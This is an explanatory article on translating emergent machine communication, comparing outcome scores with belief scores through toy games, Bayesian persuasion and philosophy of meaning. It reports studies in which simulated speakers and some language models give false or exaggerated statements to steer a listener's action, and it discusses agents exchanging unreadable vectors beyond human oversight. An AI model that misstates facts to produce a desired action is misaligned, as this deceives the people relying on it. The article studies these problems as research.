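# Translations of machine messages that preserve task outcomes but misstate what the messages mean

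## What is being translated, and how can a translation be scored?

Emergent communication is the study of message codes that artificial agents develop among themselves while they learn a task together. The agents start without a shared vocabulary, so their first messages are noise. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward on the task, and over many rounds some of the noise turns into signals that a partner can act on. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the field as a way to simulate how communication systems like human language arise from scratch.

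People mostly cannot read the resulting codes, known as emergent protocols, so researchers try to translate them into human language. A translation can fail even when its reader does exactly the right thing, because it can leave the reader with a false or much reduced idea of what the machine's message conveyed. Whether a translation has failed in this way depends on how one defines a message's meaning and how one checks the translation. Little work has been done on this question, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes the interpretation of agents' messages as not yet extensively studied.

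Some agents exchange strings of arbitrary symbols. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025), one agent looks at a photograph and sends six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and a second agent uses them to pick the photograph from a set of candidates. Other agents exchange vectors, which are lists of numbers.

### The driving game

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) introduces the translation problem with a game in which two cars move on a road map of 8 by 8 squares. Each car has a randomly chosen start and goal, and neither can see the other. At every step, each car moves forward or back, turns left or right, or waits, and it also sends a vector as a message. Both cars receive the same reward, so each does well only if both reach their goals without a collision. They have to coordinate where their routes cross at a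 junction.

A neural network drives each car. Its inputs at each step are what the car observes (its own position and heading, its goal, and which map it is on), a memory vector from the previous step, and the other car's last message. It outputs an estimate of the reward each possible action would bring, a new memory vector, and a message of 64 numbers. One network's message is the other's input, so the training algorithm can trace an error in the listener's estimates back through the message and adjust the speaker's network too. Through these adjustments, a code forms without anyone designing it.

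Andreas and colleagues also had paid online workers play the game. They told the workers to imagine driving in thick fog, unable to see another car on the road but able to talk to its driver. Messages had to be one to three words long, and each player had to send at least one per game. The resulting 382 games are a record of how humans talk in the cars' situation.

The cars could avoid crashing at the junction in more than one way. They might send their exact coordinates at every step, or they might only signal when they enter and leave the junction. If the messages were in English, an observer could read the transcript to find out which. But the messages are lists of 64 numbers, which Andreas and colleagues call "neuralese", so an observer can see that the cars don't crash but can't tell which method they are using.

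### Why ordinary translation methods do not apply

Most machine translation systems learn from parallel text, large collections of sentences that humans have translated (Downey et al., 2022, *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*). No such collection exists for neuralese, and it has no bilingual speakers who could produce one.

An obvious substitute, treating messages as translations if people and agents often send them in the same situations, can mistranslate because people and agents may be following different strategies. Slides by Andreas and colleagues give an example from the driving game, where a vector that reports a move from one pair of coordinates to another is matched with the human phrase "in the intersection". Both messages fit the situation, but they carry different information. The slides also give the example of a hard mathematical question, to which people tend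 to reply "not sure" while a machine that can work it out replies with its own word for "yes". This method would treat those two replies as translations of each other.

People and agents do share the game, so Andreas and colleagues use messages from agents playing with agents and humans playing with humans, and connect the two sets through the situations in which players send them. Levy and colleagues class this method among those that need paired data, which conflicts with the account Andreas and colleagues give in their 2017 paper. The description better fits that paper's comparison method, which matches agents' messages to states that already have human labels. Levy and colleagues train a general translation system on two unpaired collections, the agents' messages and a set of English photo captions.

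### From a message to a belief

The speaker is the agent that observes something and sends a message, and the listener is the agent or person that receives the message and acts. The state is what the speaker observed and the listener cannot see. In the driving game, the cars take turns as speaker and listener, and the state is mainly the position of the speaker's car. A translator is any procedure that maps a machine message to a human-language text, or the reverse. A belief is the set of probabilities that a listener assigns to the possible states after reading a message.

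Invented numbers show how a message produces a belief. Suppose there are only two states: the other car is in the junction, or it is elsewhere. Before any message arrives, the listener gives these probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose also that the other car sends a certain vector 90% of the time when it is in the junction and 10% of the time when it is elsewhere. The vector arrives. The listener multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the vector in that state:

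- in the junction: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- elsewhere: 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075

The two products add up to 0.3, the overall chance of receiving this vector. Dividing each product by 0.3 gives the new belief, which is 0.75 for the junction and 0.25 for elsewhere. This is Bayes' rule. With $x_a$ for the speaker's state, $x_b$ for what the listener itself observes and $z$ for the message, the general form is

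$$p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a \mid x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a' \mid x_b)}$$

The important quantity is $p(z \mid x_a)$, which is how often the speaker sends each message in each state. For the agents, Andreas and colleagues get this from the trained networks. For people, they fit a small network to the game transcripts to predict the words a person would use in a given state. Neither humans nor these agents explicitly compute the sum above, and the paper relies on earlier work that models both as Bayesian reasoners.

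The same calculation works for a phrase. If people say "close now" 60% of the time when in the junction and 20% of the time elsewhere, both products come to 0.15, so a listener who hears the phrase assigns a probability of 0.5 to each state. A vector and an English phrase can therefore be compared despite their different forms, because each corresponds to a set of probabilities over the same states.

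### Two accounts of meaning, and two scores

Andreas and colleagues consider two accounts of what a message means. On the semantic account, the meaning is the belief the message induces about the speaker's state, $p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$. On the pragmatic account, it is the behaviour the message induces in the listener, $p(u_b \mid z, x_b)$, where $u_b$ is the listener's action. The same translation can score differently on the two accounts. For example, suppose a listener waits whenever it thinks the chance of a car in the junction is 0.4 or more. Its estimate is 0.75 after it receives the vector and 0.5 after it receives the phrase "close now", so it waits in both cases. The phrase is therefore a perfect translation of the vector on the pragmatic account, but it loses a good part of the information on the semantic account.

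Each account suggests a way of scoring translators. If behaviour is what matters, one can place the translator between speaker and listener, let them play, and record an outcome score, such as reward or the share of games completed. This score is a little cruder than the pragmatic account itself, because different actions can earn the same reward, as when one car avoids a crash by waiting and another by turning away.

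If belief is what matters, a translation can be given a belief score, which measures how accurately a reader can tell from it which state the speaker was in. Andreas and colleagues test this with a game in which a listener sees a translated message and two possible states, and guesses which one is the speaker's. Blind guessing scores 50%. Perfect accuracy may be impossible, because the original message may be vague. In the example above, even a reader who fully understood the vector and always guessed "junction" on receiving it would be wrong a quarter of the time. A belief score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a listener does with the original message.

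In some games the two scores measure the same thing. In a reference game, the speaker describes a target and the listener has to pick it out from several candidates, so doing the task means identifying what the speaker had in mind. For this reason, Andreas and colleagues ran a separate behaviour test only for the driving game. Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) also rely on a reference game in *Speaking Your Language*. They sent the receiving agent messages using parts of a lexicon they had worked out for their agents' language. The agent succeeded over 78% of the time, and they took this as confirmation that they had interpreted the language correctly. The inference is reasonable to the extent that the game forces the receiver to use everything in the message. A driving game would give much weaker support, because many different beliefs can lead a driver to brake.

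Levy and colleagues instead compare each translation with captions that people wrote for the photograph the agent saw. Translations from their best-scoring protocol reached 9.21 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, while those of messages from untrained agents scored almost zero, so the translations do recover some information. But a caption records what a person noticed in the photograph, which may differ from what the agent encoded in six symbols. One translation added "and a mouse" to a scene that showed no mouse, and Levy and colleagues suspect the system was extending its sentence to the usual length of a caption. They suggest that later work should translate messages into English and back, and use the receiving agent to judge how much detail survives.

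### Measuring the gap between two beliefs

To say how much a translation changes a belief, we need a measure of distance between sets of probabilities. Two measures recur in this literature. Below, $P$ is the belief after the original vector (0.75 junction, 0.25 elsewhere) and $Q$ is the belief after "close now" (0.5 junction, 0.5 elsewhere).

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

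$$\delta(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

For the two beliefs here, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. It runs from 0, when the beliefs are identical, to 1, when they share no possible state. Tulsiani (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* that it is the largest difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate that any test could achieve in telling $P$ from $Q$ with a single sample.

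The notes also prove that if a reward always lies between 0 and some maximum $B$, its expected values under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $B \times \delta(P, Q)$. Suppose the reward for waiting is 1 when the other car is in the junction and 0 when it is not. A listener with belief $P$ expects a reward of 0.75 from waiting, and a listener with belief $Q$ expects 0.5. The difference of 0.25 equals the limit.

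Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each state, and averages these logarithms using the probabilities in $P$ as weights:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Roughly, it measures how much more surprised, on average, a reader who uses $Q$ will be than one who uses $P$, when the states occur with the probabilities in $P$. With logarithms to base 2, the example gives 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), which is about 0.189 bits. Natural logarithms give about 0.131 nats, because changing the base changes only the unit.

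KL divergence is zero only when the beliefs are identical, but it is not a distance in the everyday sense because the order matters, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ here gives 0.208 bits. It can also be infinite, as Tulsiani shows with a three-outcome example. In the driving game, this would happen if the translator produced "far away" and people never said that while in the junction. The listener would then give the junction a probability of zero, although it was the more likely state under the original vector. The total variation distance in that case is 0.75. KL divergence from the original belief to the new one has no upper limit, so it penalises false certainty far more heavily than vagueness.

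### Who needs which score

Andreas and colleagues grant that translating by behaviour is the natural choice for someone who only wants people and agents to work together. A person sharing a junction with an automated car needs to brake at the right moments. If a loose translation gets them to do so, a more exact one may be no use to them.

Other users want to know what the agents are telling each other. Slides by Andreas and colleagues mention diagnosing errors and learning from the solutions that agents find. An engineer investigating a near miss has to know whether the cars had been exchanging positions or only announcing their entry into the junction, because the answer affects both the repair and what to expect on a new road layout or with a third car. The engineer cannot learn this from a high outcome score on the old roads. Andreas and colleagues side with these users. Their translator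 picks the phrase that induces the belief closest to the one the original message induces, and they justify this choice with a toy game of shapes and levers in which the translation that leads to the right action is false. They still test the driving game both ways, because they think a user should be able to infer what a system believes and also to work with it.

People now want readable accounts of language models' messages too. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods by which language-model agents pass their internal vectors directly to one another instead of writing text. This can save computation and keep information that a short written message would drop, but people cannot read the vectors without extra tools, and Liu recommends ordinary language wherever people need to oversee the exchange. An auditor reading such vectors through a translator would need to know the translator's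 belief score, which cannot be determined from the agents' success at their task.

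## How can a wrong translation lead to the right action?

A listener usually has far fewer possible actions than possible beliefs, so many different beliefs lead to the same action. A wrong translation can therefore still lead the listener to the right action. It may contain a falsehood that happens to lead there, or it may be true but leave out most of the message. The listener may also act on an incidental feature of the translation, such as a stock phrase, whatever the other words mean.

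Small invented games make each of these measurable. In the games below, the outcome score is the chance that the listener takes the right action, and the belief score is the probability a reader of the translation assigns to the speaker's true state. Both are averages over all the speaker's possible states.

### A false word that earns more reward

In the game of shapes and levers from Andreas and colleagues, the speaker secretly receives one of three shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon, or a small one with many sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The speaker's language has a name for each shape, but the listener's has only two words, "few" and "many", which refer to the number of sides. Two players who share the speaker's language can always succeed, while two who share the listener's language succeed at most two times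 out of three.

A translator now translates between a speaker of the richer language and a listener who knows only the poorer one, and the three shapes are equally likely. The hexagon is the difficult case because "many" is true of both it and the small shape. A listener who hears "many" gives each a probability of 1/2 and has no reason to prefer either lever. If it picks one at random, it will be correct half the time. "Few" is false of the hexagon, but the only few-sided shape in the game is also large, so a listener who hears "few" pulls the correct lever every time.

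| Speaker's shape | Hexagon as "many": chance of right lever | Hexagon as "many": probability given to true shape | Hexagon as "few": chance of right lever | Hexagon as "few": probability given to true shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, few sides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large hexagon | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Small, many sides | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The truthful translator has a better belief score than the false one but a worse outcome score. With only "few" and "many" available, no translator can get a belief score above 2/3 or an outcome score above 5/6 from this listener. Anyone who searches for the translator with the highest outcome score will end up with the false one.

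The false translator's advantage depends on what the listener does when undecided. Its outcome score rises to 1 if the listener always pulls "small" on hearing "many", and drops to 2/3 if the listener always pulls "large". The truthful translator gets 2/3 in every case, so the false one never does worse. These scores assume that the listener keeps taking "few" in its ordinary sense, since a listener that learned the translator's habits would draw different conclusions from the word.

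Andreas and colleagues remark that the translator here might have to "lie" to get the correct action. It has to because the listener's language lacks a word for "large". With such a word, the translator could translate the message accurately and still get the listener to pull the right lever.

### Decision regions

The set of all beliefs under which the same action is best is that action's decision region. Write $p(x)$ for the probability the listener gives to state $x$, and $r(x, u)$ for the reward that action $u$ earns in that state. A belief $p$ lies in the region of action $a$ when

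$$\sum_x p(x)\, r(x, a) \ge \sum_x p(x)\, r(x, u) \quad \text{for every other action } u.$$

In the shapes game, the region for "large" contains every belief that gives the two large shapes a combined probability of more than 1/2, and the region for "small" contains every belief that gives them less than 1/2. A belief that gives them exactly 1/2 is on the border.

A listener who understood the speaker's own word for the hexagon would be certain of the hexagon, a belief well inside the "large" region. The translation "few" makes the listener certain of a different shape. The total variation distance between the two beliefs is 1, the maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the other shape is also large, so the belief is still well inside the region. The translation "many" moves the belief only half as far, with a total variation distance of 1/2 and a KL divergence of 1 bit, but puts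 it on the region's border. An outcome score depends only on which region the belief falls in, so it favours "few", even though "few" moves the belief further from the correct one.

A courtroom example from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, shows how much a belief can vary within one region. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts whenever she puts the chance of guilt at 0.5 or higher. Before hearing any evidence, she puts it at 0.3. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose what kind of investigation to run, but he has to report the result honestly. The best investigation for him incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the judge's belief in guilt is

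$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7} = 0.5,$$

which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The prosecutor would gain nothing by making her more certain, because 0.5 and 1 lead to the same verdict. Similarly, a translator chosen for the actions it produces has no reason to bring the reader's belief any closer to the truth once the belief is in the right region.

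If the listener sometimes makes mistakes, it can help to give it a belief that favours the right action more strongly than the facts justify. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated a game that shows this in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*. The listener picks one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker can tell it the value of one feature. The listener usually picks the object that seems best, but the smaller that object's apparent advantage, the more often it picks another.

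Circles are worth 1 in this game. Suppose that only one of the three objects is a circle and that it is the best of them. With the simulation's settings, a listener who learns the true value of circles picks the circle with probability $e^{3}/(e^{3}+2)$, or about 91%. The truth is therefore useful, but if the speaker exaggerates and claims that circles are worth 2, the probability rises to $e^{6}/(e^{6}+2)$, or about 99.5%.

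Sumers and colleagues ran simulated speakers through all 84 possible sets of three objects. Speakers that aimed to get the best object chosen made true statements only 33% of the time, yet their listeners picked the best object in 77% of cases and earned an average reward of 1.18. Speakers that aimed only to give listeners accurate beliefs were always truthful, but their listeners picked the best object half the time and earned 0.539. Some of the difference comes from relevance rather than falsehood, because the truthful speakers chose among true statements at random and often described features that didn't affect the choice.

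In experiments by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, people also gave some weight to each aim when truth and usefulness conflicted. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave a version of the game to language models that are now long out of date. From each model's choices, they estimated the weight it put on usefulness, on a scale from 0 (only truth counts) to 1 (only usefulness counts). For the chat version of Llama 2, the weight rose from 0.68 to 0.90 when the model reasoned before answering. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and still generally helpful. They had 30 statements to choose from, so they could usually find one that was both true and useful. The translator in the shapes game has only two words and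 no such option.

### A true summary that leaves out most of the message

Suppose instead that there are eight equally likely shapes, each large or small and with three, four, five or six sides. The speaker's message names the exact shape, and the listener again pulls a lever according to size. A translator translates every message about a large shape as "a large one" and every message about a small shape as "a small one". This is a coarse summary, a true translation that keeps only the distinctions the task needs.

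The listener always pulls the right lever, so the outcome score is 1. But a reader of "a large one" has four large shapes to choose from and gives the true shape a probability of only 1/4, while a reader who understood the original message would give it a probability of 1. Naming one of eight equally likely shapes takes three bits, and the translation conveys only one bit.

The summary does not lower the reward because an action that is best under two beliefs is also best under any average of them. Each action's expected reward under the average is the same average of its expected rewards under the two beliefs. The belief that "a large one" produces is the average of the four beliefs that the exact messages would have produced. All four lie in the decision region for "large", so their average does too. A translator can therefore merge any messages whose beliefs share a decision region without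 lowering the outcome score.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever payoff a sender can achieve with some signal, it can also achieve with a signal that only recommends an action, which the receiver then follows. In the lever game, "pull the large lever" gets the same outcome score as an exact description of the shape. Selecting translators by outcome score therefore doesn't ensure that they preserve anything in a message beyond the action it supports.

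Leaving out detail is often sensible. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people asked the time often round it to a multiple of five minutes, but give the exact time if the person asking is setting a watch. Rounding is harmless when the other person only wants to know whether they are running late. A coarse summary is also harmless if its reader only has to make the decision it was written for, or knows it is a summary and can ask for the rest.

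A true but incomplete translation misleads when someone presents it as the message's full meaning. An engineer who reads a transcript containing only "a large one" and "a small one" will probably conclude that the agents use only two signals, and perhaps that the speaker can't tell a triangle from a hexagon. Both conclusions are false, even though each line of the transcript is true. The same problem arises in the driving game from the previous section if a message giving exact coordinates is translated as "in the intersection".

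Neither score detects this mistake. The belief score of 1/4 measures how much detail about the shape is missing, whether or not the reader knows that the translator dropped something. A label such as "number of sides omitted" would leave both scores unchanged, but it would stop the engineer from drawing the wrong conclusions about the agents.

### A phrase that triggers the action

In a second version of the example, the eight shapes and the size levers stay the same, but the translator describes one of the eight shapes at random, ignoring the speaker's description. If the speaker's shape is large, the translator also puts "Please note:" at the front. A message about a large hexagon might come out as "Please note: a small triangle", and one about a small square as "a large pentagon".

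A listener trained only on reward learns to rely on the opening phrase and ignore the useless description. It pulls "large" when the phrase is there and "small" when it isn't, and gets an outcome score of 1. A person who takes the descriptions at face value will get the shape right one time in eight, no better than guessing. The phrase is an incidental cue, a feature of a translation that triggers the right action without stating the speaker's information.

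Replacing words shows that the listener relies on "Please note:" and ignores the descriptions. Suppose an experimenter swaps each description for that of another random shape, or for the name of a weekday, and leaves "Please note:" where it was. The listener pulls the same levers as before, and the outcome score is still 1. If the experimenter instead removes "Please note:" and keeps the descriptions, the listener pulls the "small" lever every time and the score falls to 1/2. With this listener, the outcome score can therefore be 1 whether the descriptions are all true, all false or random.

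A listener could also use the length of the translation instead of the phrase. "Please note: a small triangle" has five words and "a large pentagon" has three, so a listener that counted words would pull the same levers. The experimenter could tell the two listeners apart by adding two unrelated words to every short translation. The listener that looks for the phrase would still be right every time, while the one that counts words would pull "large" for everything and be right half the time.

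The phrase alone moves the trained listener's belief into the decision region for "large", and the description doesn't move it at all. The belief score therefore depends on the reader. Someone who knew about the phrase could work out the shape's size and give the true shape a probability of 1/4, as with the coarse summary. Someone who reads the translations as ordinary English gives it 1/8 on average, which is the relevant figure for people who use a translator to find out what a machine communicated.

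The explanations that language models give for their answers raise a related problem. One test of an explanation is whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that the observer can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the explanation's quality. The question alone may make the answer obvious, or the explanation may give the answer away, which they call leakage. They count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked in one set of commonsense questions.

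Hase and colleagues also score human-written explanations, for which the observer has to predict the human answer instead of a model's. In one example, the question is when people buy more products, and the human answer is "economic boom". The explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The observer predicted the human answer correctly from the question alone but got it wrong after reading the explanation, perhaps because it just matched the words of the explanation to an option.

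To correct for such effects, Hase and colleagues measure how much an explanation improves the observer's accuracy over the question alone. They measure this separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two results with equal weight. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, and a leaked answer, unlike "Please note:", states something relevant. But in both cases the observer or listener can succeed without using the rest of the text.

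### Changing the task

A new task exposes a bad translation if the belief the translation produces leads to a different action than the belief the original message would have produced. Suppose the levers in the three-shape game now sort the shapes by number of sides. A listener who hears "few" for the hexagon then pulls the wrong lever every time. The false translator's outcome score falls from 5/6 to 2/3, and the truthful translator's rises from 2/3 to 1. The translators now rank in the same order by outcome score as by belief score.

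In the game with eight shapes, suppose one lever stands for three or four sides and the other for five or six. "A large one" doesn't help the listener choose between them, so the listener is right half the time. The translator that adds "Please note:" does no better, because the phrase carries no information about sides and a random description matches the right lever only half the time. A listener who understood the original messages would still be right every time in both games.

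Sumers and colleagues found a similar loss in simulations where the rules stayed the same and only the objects changed. They took the messages that speakers had chosen for one set of three objects and calculated the average reward that listeners who believed them would earn across all 84 sets. When the speakers had aimed to produce the best action, the listeners' average reward fell from 1.18 to 0.486, slightly less than the 0.539 they earned from randomly chosen true messages. When these speakers chose a message with all nine objects in view, the share of true statements rose from 33% to 44%, and the listeners' average reward across the 84 sets rose to 0.748.

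A false message can still be reasonably useful on a new task. In another version of the simulation, speakers always sent one of the most effective messages for the set in front of them, rather than just favouring such messages. More than half of the messages from speakers aiming at the best action were false, but their average reward across all the sets was 0.690, higher than for random true messages. Exaggerating a feature that matters can help more than accurately describing an irrelevant one. Testing a translation on a single new task may therefore fail to show that it is false.

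The table gives both scores for the constructed cases, and the outcome score after the levers change. The first two rows involve three possible shapes and the last two involve eight, so each belief score should be compared with the score for blind guessing.

| Translation | Outcome score (levers by size) | Belief score | Belief score for blind guessing | Outcome score (levers by sides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
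| Hexagon as "many" (true, for comparison) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Hexagon as "few" (false content) | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| "A large one" or "a small one" (coarse summary) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Random shape, with "Please note:" if large (incidental cue) | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

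## Can success at a task settle what a message means?

In the shapes games, researchers knew the speaker's language in advance, so they could check a translation just by comparing it with the original. Researchers who study an emergent protocol don't know the language in advance, and have to work out what the messages mean by watching agents succeed at a task. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how far behaviour can settle meaning.

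### Lewis's signalling game

The simplest version of the problem comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). A speaker sees which of two states the world is in, but can only send one of two signals. A listener sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Each act is right for exactly one state, and both players earn the same reward when the listener picks the right act. Lewis had in mind cases like the lantern code of the American Revolution, which *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) also uses. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and prepares the right defence.

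The speaker needs a rule that assigns a signal to each state, and the listener needs a rule that assigns an act to each signal. Each has four possible rules, which makes sixteen combinations. Two of these always succeed, and Lewis called them signalling systems. If the two states are equally likely, the other fourteen succeed half the time or never. One signalling system is the code in the story, and the other is the same code with the lanterns swapped. Both are equilibria, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own rule.

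Success in this game depends only on which act follows which state. An observer who knows that Revere always prepares the right defence still can't tell whether one lantern stands for land or for sea. The observer also has to see how many lanterns the sexton hangs in each case.

Suppose the observer sees all of this, and the right response to a land attack is to block the roads. One lantern goes up whenever the British come by land, and Revere then always blocks the roads. Two translations of the lantern fit these facts equally well: "The British are coming by land" and "Block the roads". Lewis allowed for both. Franke's *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* describes a signal's indicative meaning as the set of states in which the speaker sends it, and its imperative meaning as the set of acts it triggers. Every signal in a signalling system has both. *On assertoric and directive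 signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such meanings as hybrids between assertions and directives.

A belief score may not distinguish between the two translations either. Someone who reads "Block the roads" and knows which response suits which attack can work out that the British are coming by land. Without that knowledge, the reader learns only that someone should block the roads, and might think the sexton is Revere's commanding officer.

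### Telling a report from an instruction

Lewis thought that whether a signal is a report or an order depends on which player has more discretion. Suppose a bridge has collapsed, and blocking the roads is no longer the best response to a land attack. The lantern works as a report if Revere should take the bridge into account and choose a new response, and as an order if the sexton should take it into account and change what he hangs. We can't tell which it is from the original game, because the best response to each state never changes.

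Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, turns this idea into a game. Each player also chooses whether to deliberate, meaning to gather and process information before acting. In one state, the players earn the reward only if the speaker deliberates and the listener acts at once. In the other, they earn it only if the speaker sends the signal without deliberating and the listener deliberates before acting. A signal is an imperative if the speaker deliberates and an indicative if the listener does.

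The alarm calls of California ground squirrels suggest why this might matter in nature. The squirrels usually give one call for hawks and other aerial predators and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the aerial call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a bird that is still far off. Huttegger suggests reading the aerial call as an order to hide and the ground call as a report that leaves the listener time to decide what to do. A translator that gave the calls as "hawk" and "ground predator" would be right most of the time but miss this pattern.

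In simulations of evolving populations, every run of Huttegger's game ended with players who chose the right act and divided the deliberation correctly. In a second version, where some failures to divide it correctly still earned half the reward, about 80% of runs reached a fully successful code. The others settled on codes in which the same player always deliberated. If deliberation makes no difference to the reward, the game becomes Lewis's original and the distinction disappears. The proposal therefore requires a task in which the reward depends on who deliberates, and an observer who can tell who did.

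Zollman objected in 2011 that Huttegger's signals still carry perfect information about both the state and the act. An indicative, he argued, should settle the state and leave the act open, and an imperative should do the reverse. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes the game that Zollman proposed instead, which has one speaker and two listeners. The listeners have to take different acts, and the state determines who does which. The speaker can solve this in two ways:

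- Send both listeners the same signal, which tells them the state, and let each work out its own part. The signal settles the state, but the two listeners respond to it differently.
- Send each listener its own signal, which tells it what to do. Both listeners respond to a given signal in the same way, but the speaker sends that signal in both states, to different listeners.

Both methods earn the full reward every time, so to tell them apart, an observer has to compare how different listeners respond to the same signal. Chen also reports that Franke objects to the deliberation test on the grounds that linguists don't identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated.

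In Chen's own game, each message has two parts. The speaker sees two features of the state and the listener sees a third. The first feature determines whether the second alone is enough to choose the right act or the listener has to combine it with the third. In eight of the perfectly successful codes, each part of the message stands for one feature, so one part can be read as a marker that separates "do this" from "this is so". In sixteen other equally successful codes, at least one part has no meaning of its own, because it goes with one value of the second feature in some messages and with the opposite value in others. Simulated learners that reached one of these 24 codes reached one with separately meaningful parts only about a third of the time. A translator that assigned an English word to each part would often give a meaning to parts that have none of their own, and the agents' success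 would not reveal the error.

### Rabbits and a stockbroker

W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) gives the observer much more evidence and argues that it still isn't enough. A linguist is studying a language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating "the same", and a different translation of that phrase can make the rival reading fit the answers. Quine concluded that two people could write conflicting translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He also held that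 no further fact makes one of the manuals correct.

Philosophers still dispute this conclusion. If Quine is right, belief scores have a limit too, because the situations that contain a rabbit are exactly those that contain undetached rabbit parts, and both translations therefore give a reader the same probabilities over states. This seems unlikely to cause an engineer any trouble, though, since both readings lead to the same expectations. Calling a hexagon "few" in the shapes game is a much cruder error, which anyone who could see the speaker's shapes would catch.

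*Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* quotes a more ordinary failure from Loar's *The semantics of singular terms* (1976). Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is being interviewed on television, but neither of them realises this. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Jones's new belief is about the right man, but he has misunderstood what Smith said.

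If the possible states are just the different men who might be the stockbroker, Jones gets a perfect score for both belief and action. The mistake could emerge later in the conversation, if Jones asked whether Smith worked it out from what the man reads on the train and Smith replied that he was talking about somebody else. A belief score can catch the mistake only if the researcher defines the states finely enough to separate "the man on television is a stockbroker" from "the man on the train is a stockbroker", including the possibility that they are two people.

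Loar took the case to show that the way a hearer thinks of the man is part of what the speaker communicates. Many philosophers have since held that speaker and hearer must think of him in similar ways. *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* argues against this view with cases such as Paula telling Charlotte "You are tall". Charlotte understands, even though Paula thinks of her as the person she is addressing and Charlotte thinks of herself in the first person. The paper proposes instead that Jones identified the right man by luck and doesn't know that he did. One could test for such luck by varying the circumstances. If the interview had been with anyone else, Jones would have formed a false belief about the man on the train.

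### Agents that succeed with opposite codes

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where artificial agents coordinate perfectly but misunderstand each other. Their agents play Lewis's game. The speaker sees whether the state is red or green and sends a signal to the listener, who then opens or closes a switch. The speaker never sees the act, and the listener never sees the state, so apart from the signal they share only the reward, which is 1 for the right act and −1 for the wrong one. Neither agent knows the reward function, which is chosen at random for each run and determines whether red calls for opening the switch or closing it.

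Each agent both speaks and listens. For each signal, it keeps a running total of the reward it has earned by sending that signal in each state, and a separate total for each act it has performed after hearing the signal. It uses the first set of totals when it speaks and the second when it listens. Agents invent new signals when none of their existing ones suits the state, and they forget signals they haven't used in their last 20 episodes. They also explore by making some choices at random, at a rate that falls from 20% to zero over the first 5,000 episodes.

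In each run, the agents develop their signals over 10,000 episodes, then meet new partners for another 10,000. Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and averaged the results. Besides reward, they measured "intent met", the share of episodes in which the listener chose the act that the speaker would have chosen if it had heard the signal. An episode that earns a positive reward without meeting the speaker's intent counts as a successful misunderstanding.

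At the end of the first phase, pairs of agents had an average reward of 1.00, the maximum, and were using about two signals. Intent met was 0.49. This average hides a split, because in about 40% of runs the intent was met nearly always, and in another 40% almost never. (The standard deviation was 0.49, about as large as it could be, so the true shares were probably somewhat higher than 40%.)

Two agents can succeed every time while using the signals in opposite ways. Suppose, for example, that red calls for opening a switch, green calls for closing it, and the two signals are X and Y.

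| Agent | Sees red | Sees green | Hears X | Hears Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | sends X | sends Y | closes | opens |
| Ben | sends Y | sends X | opens | closes |

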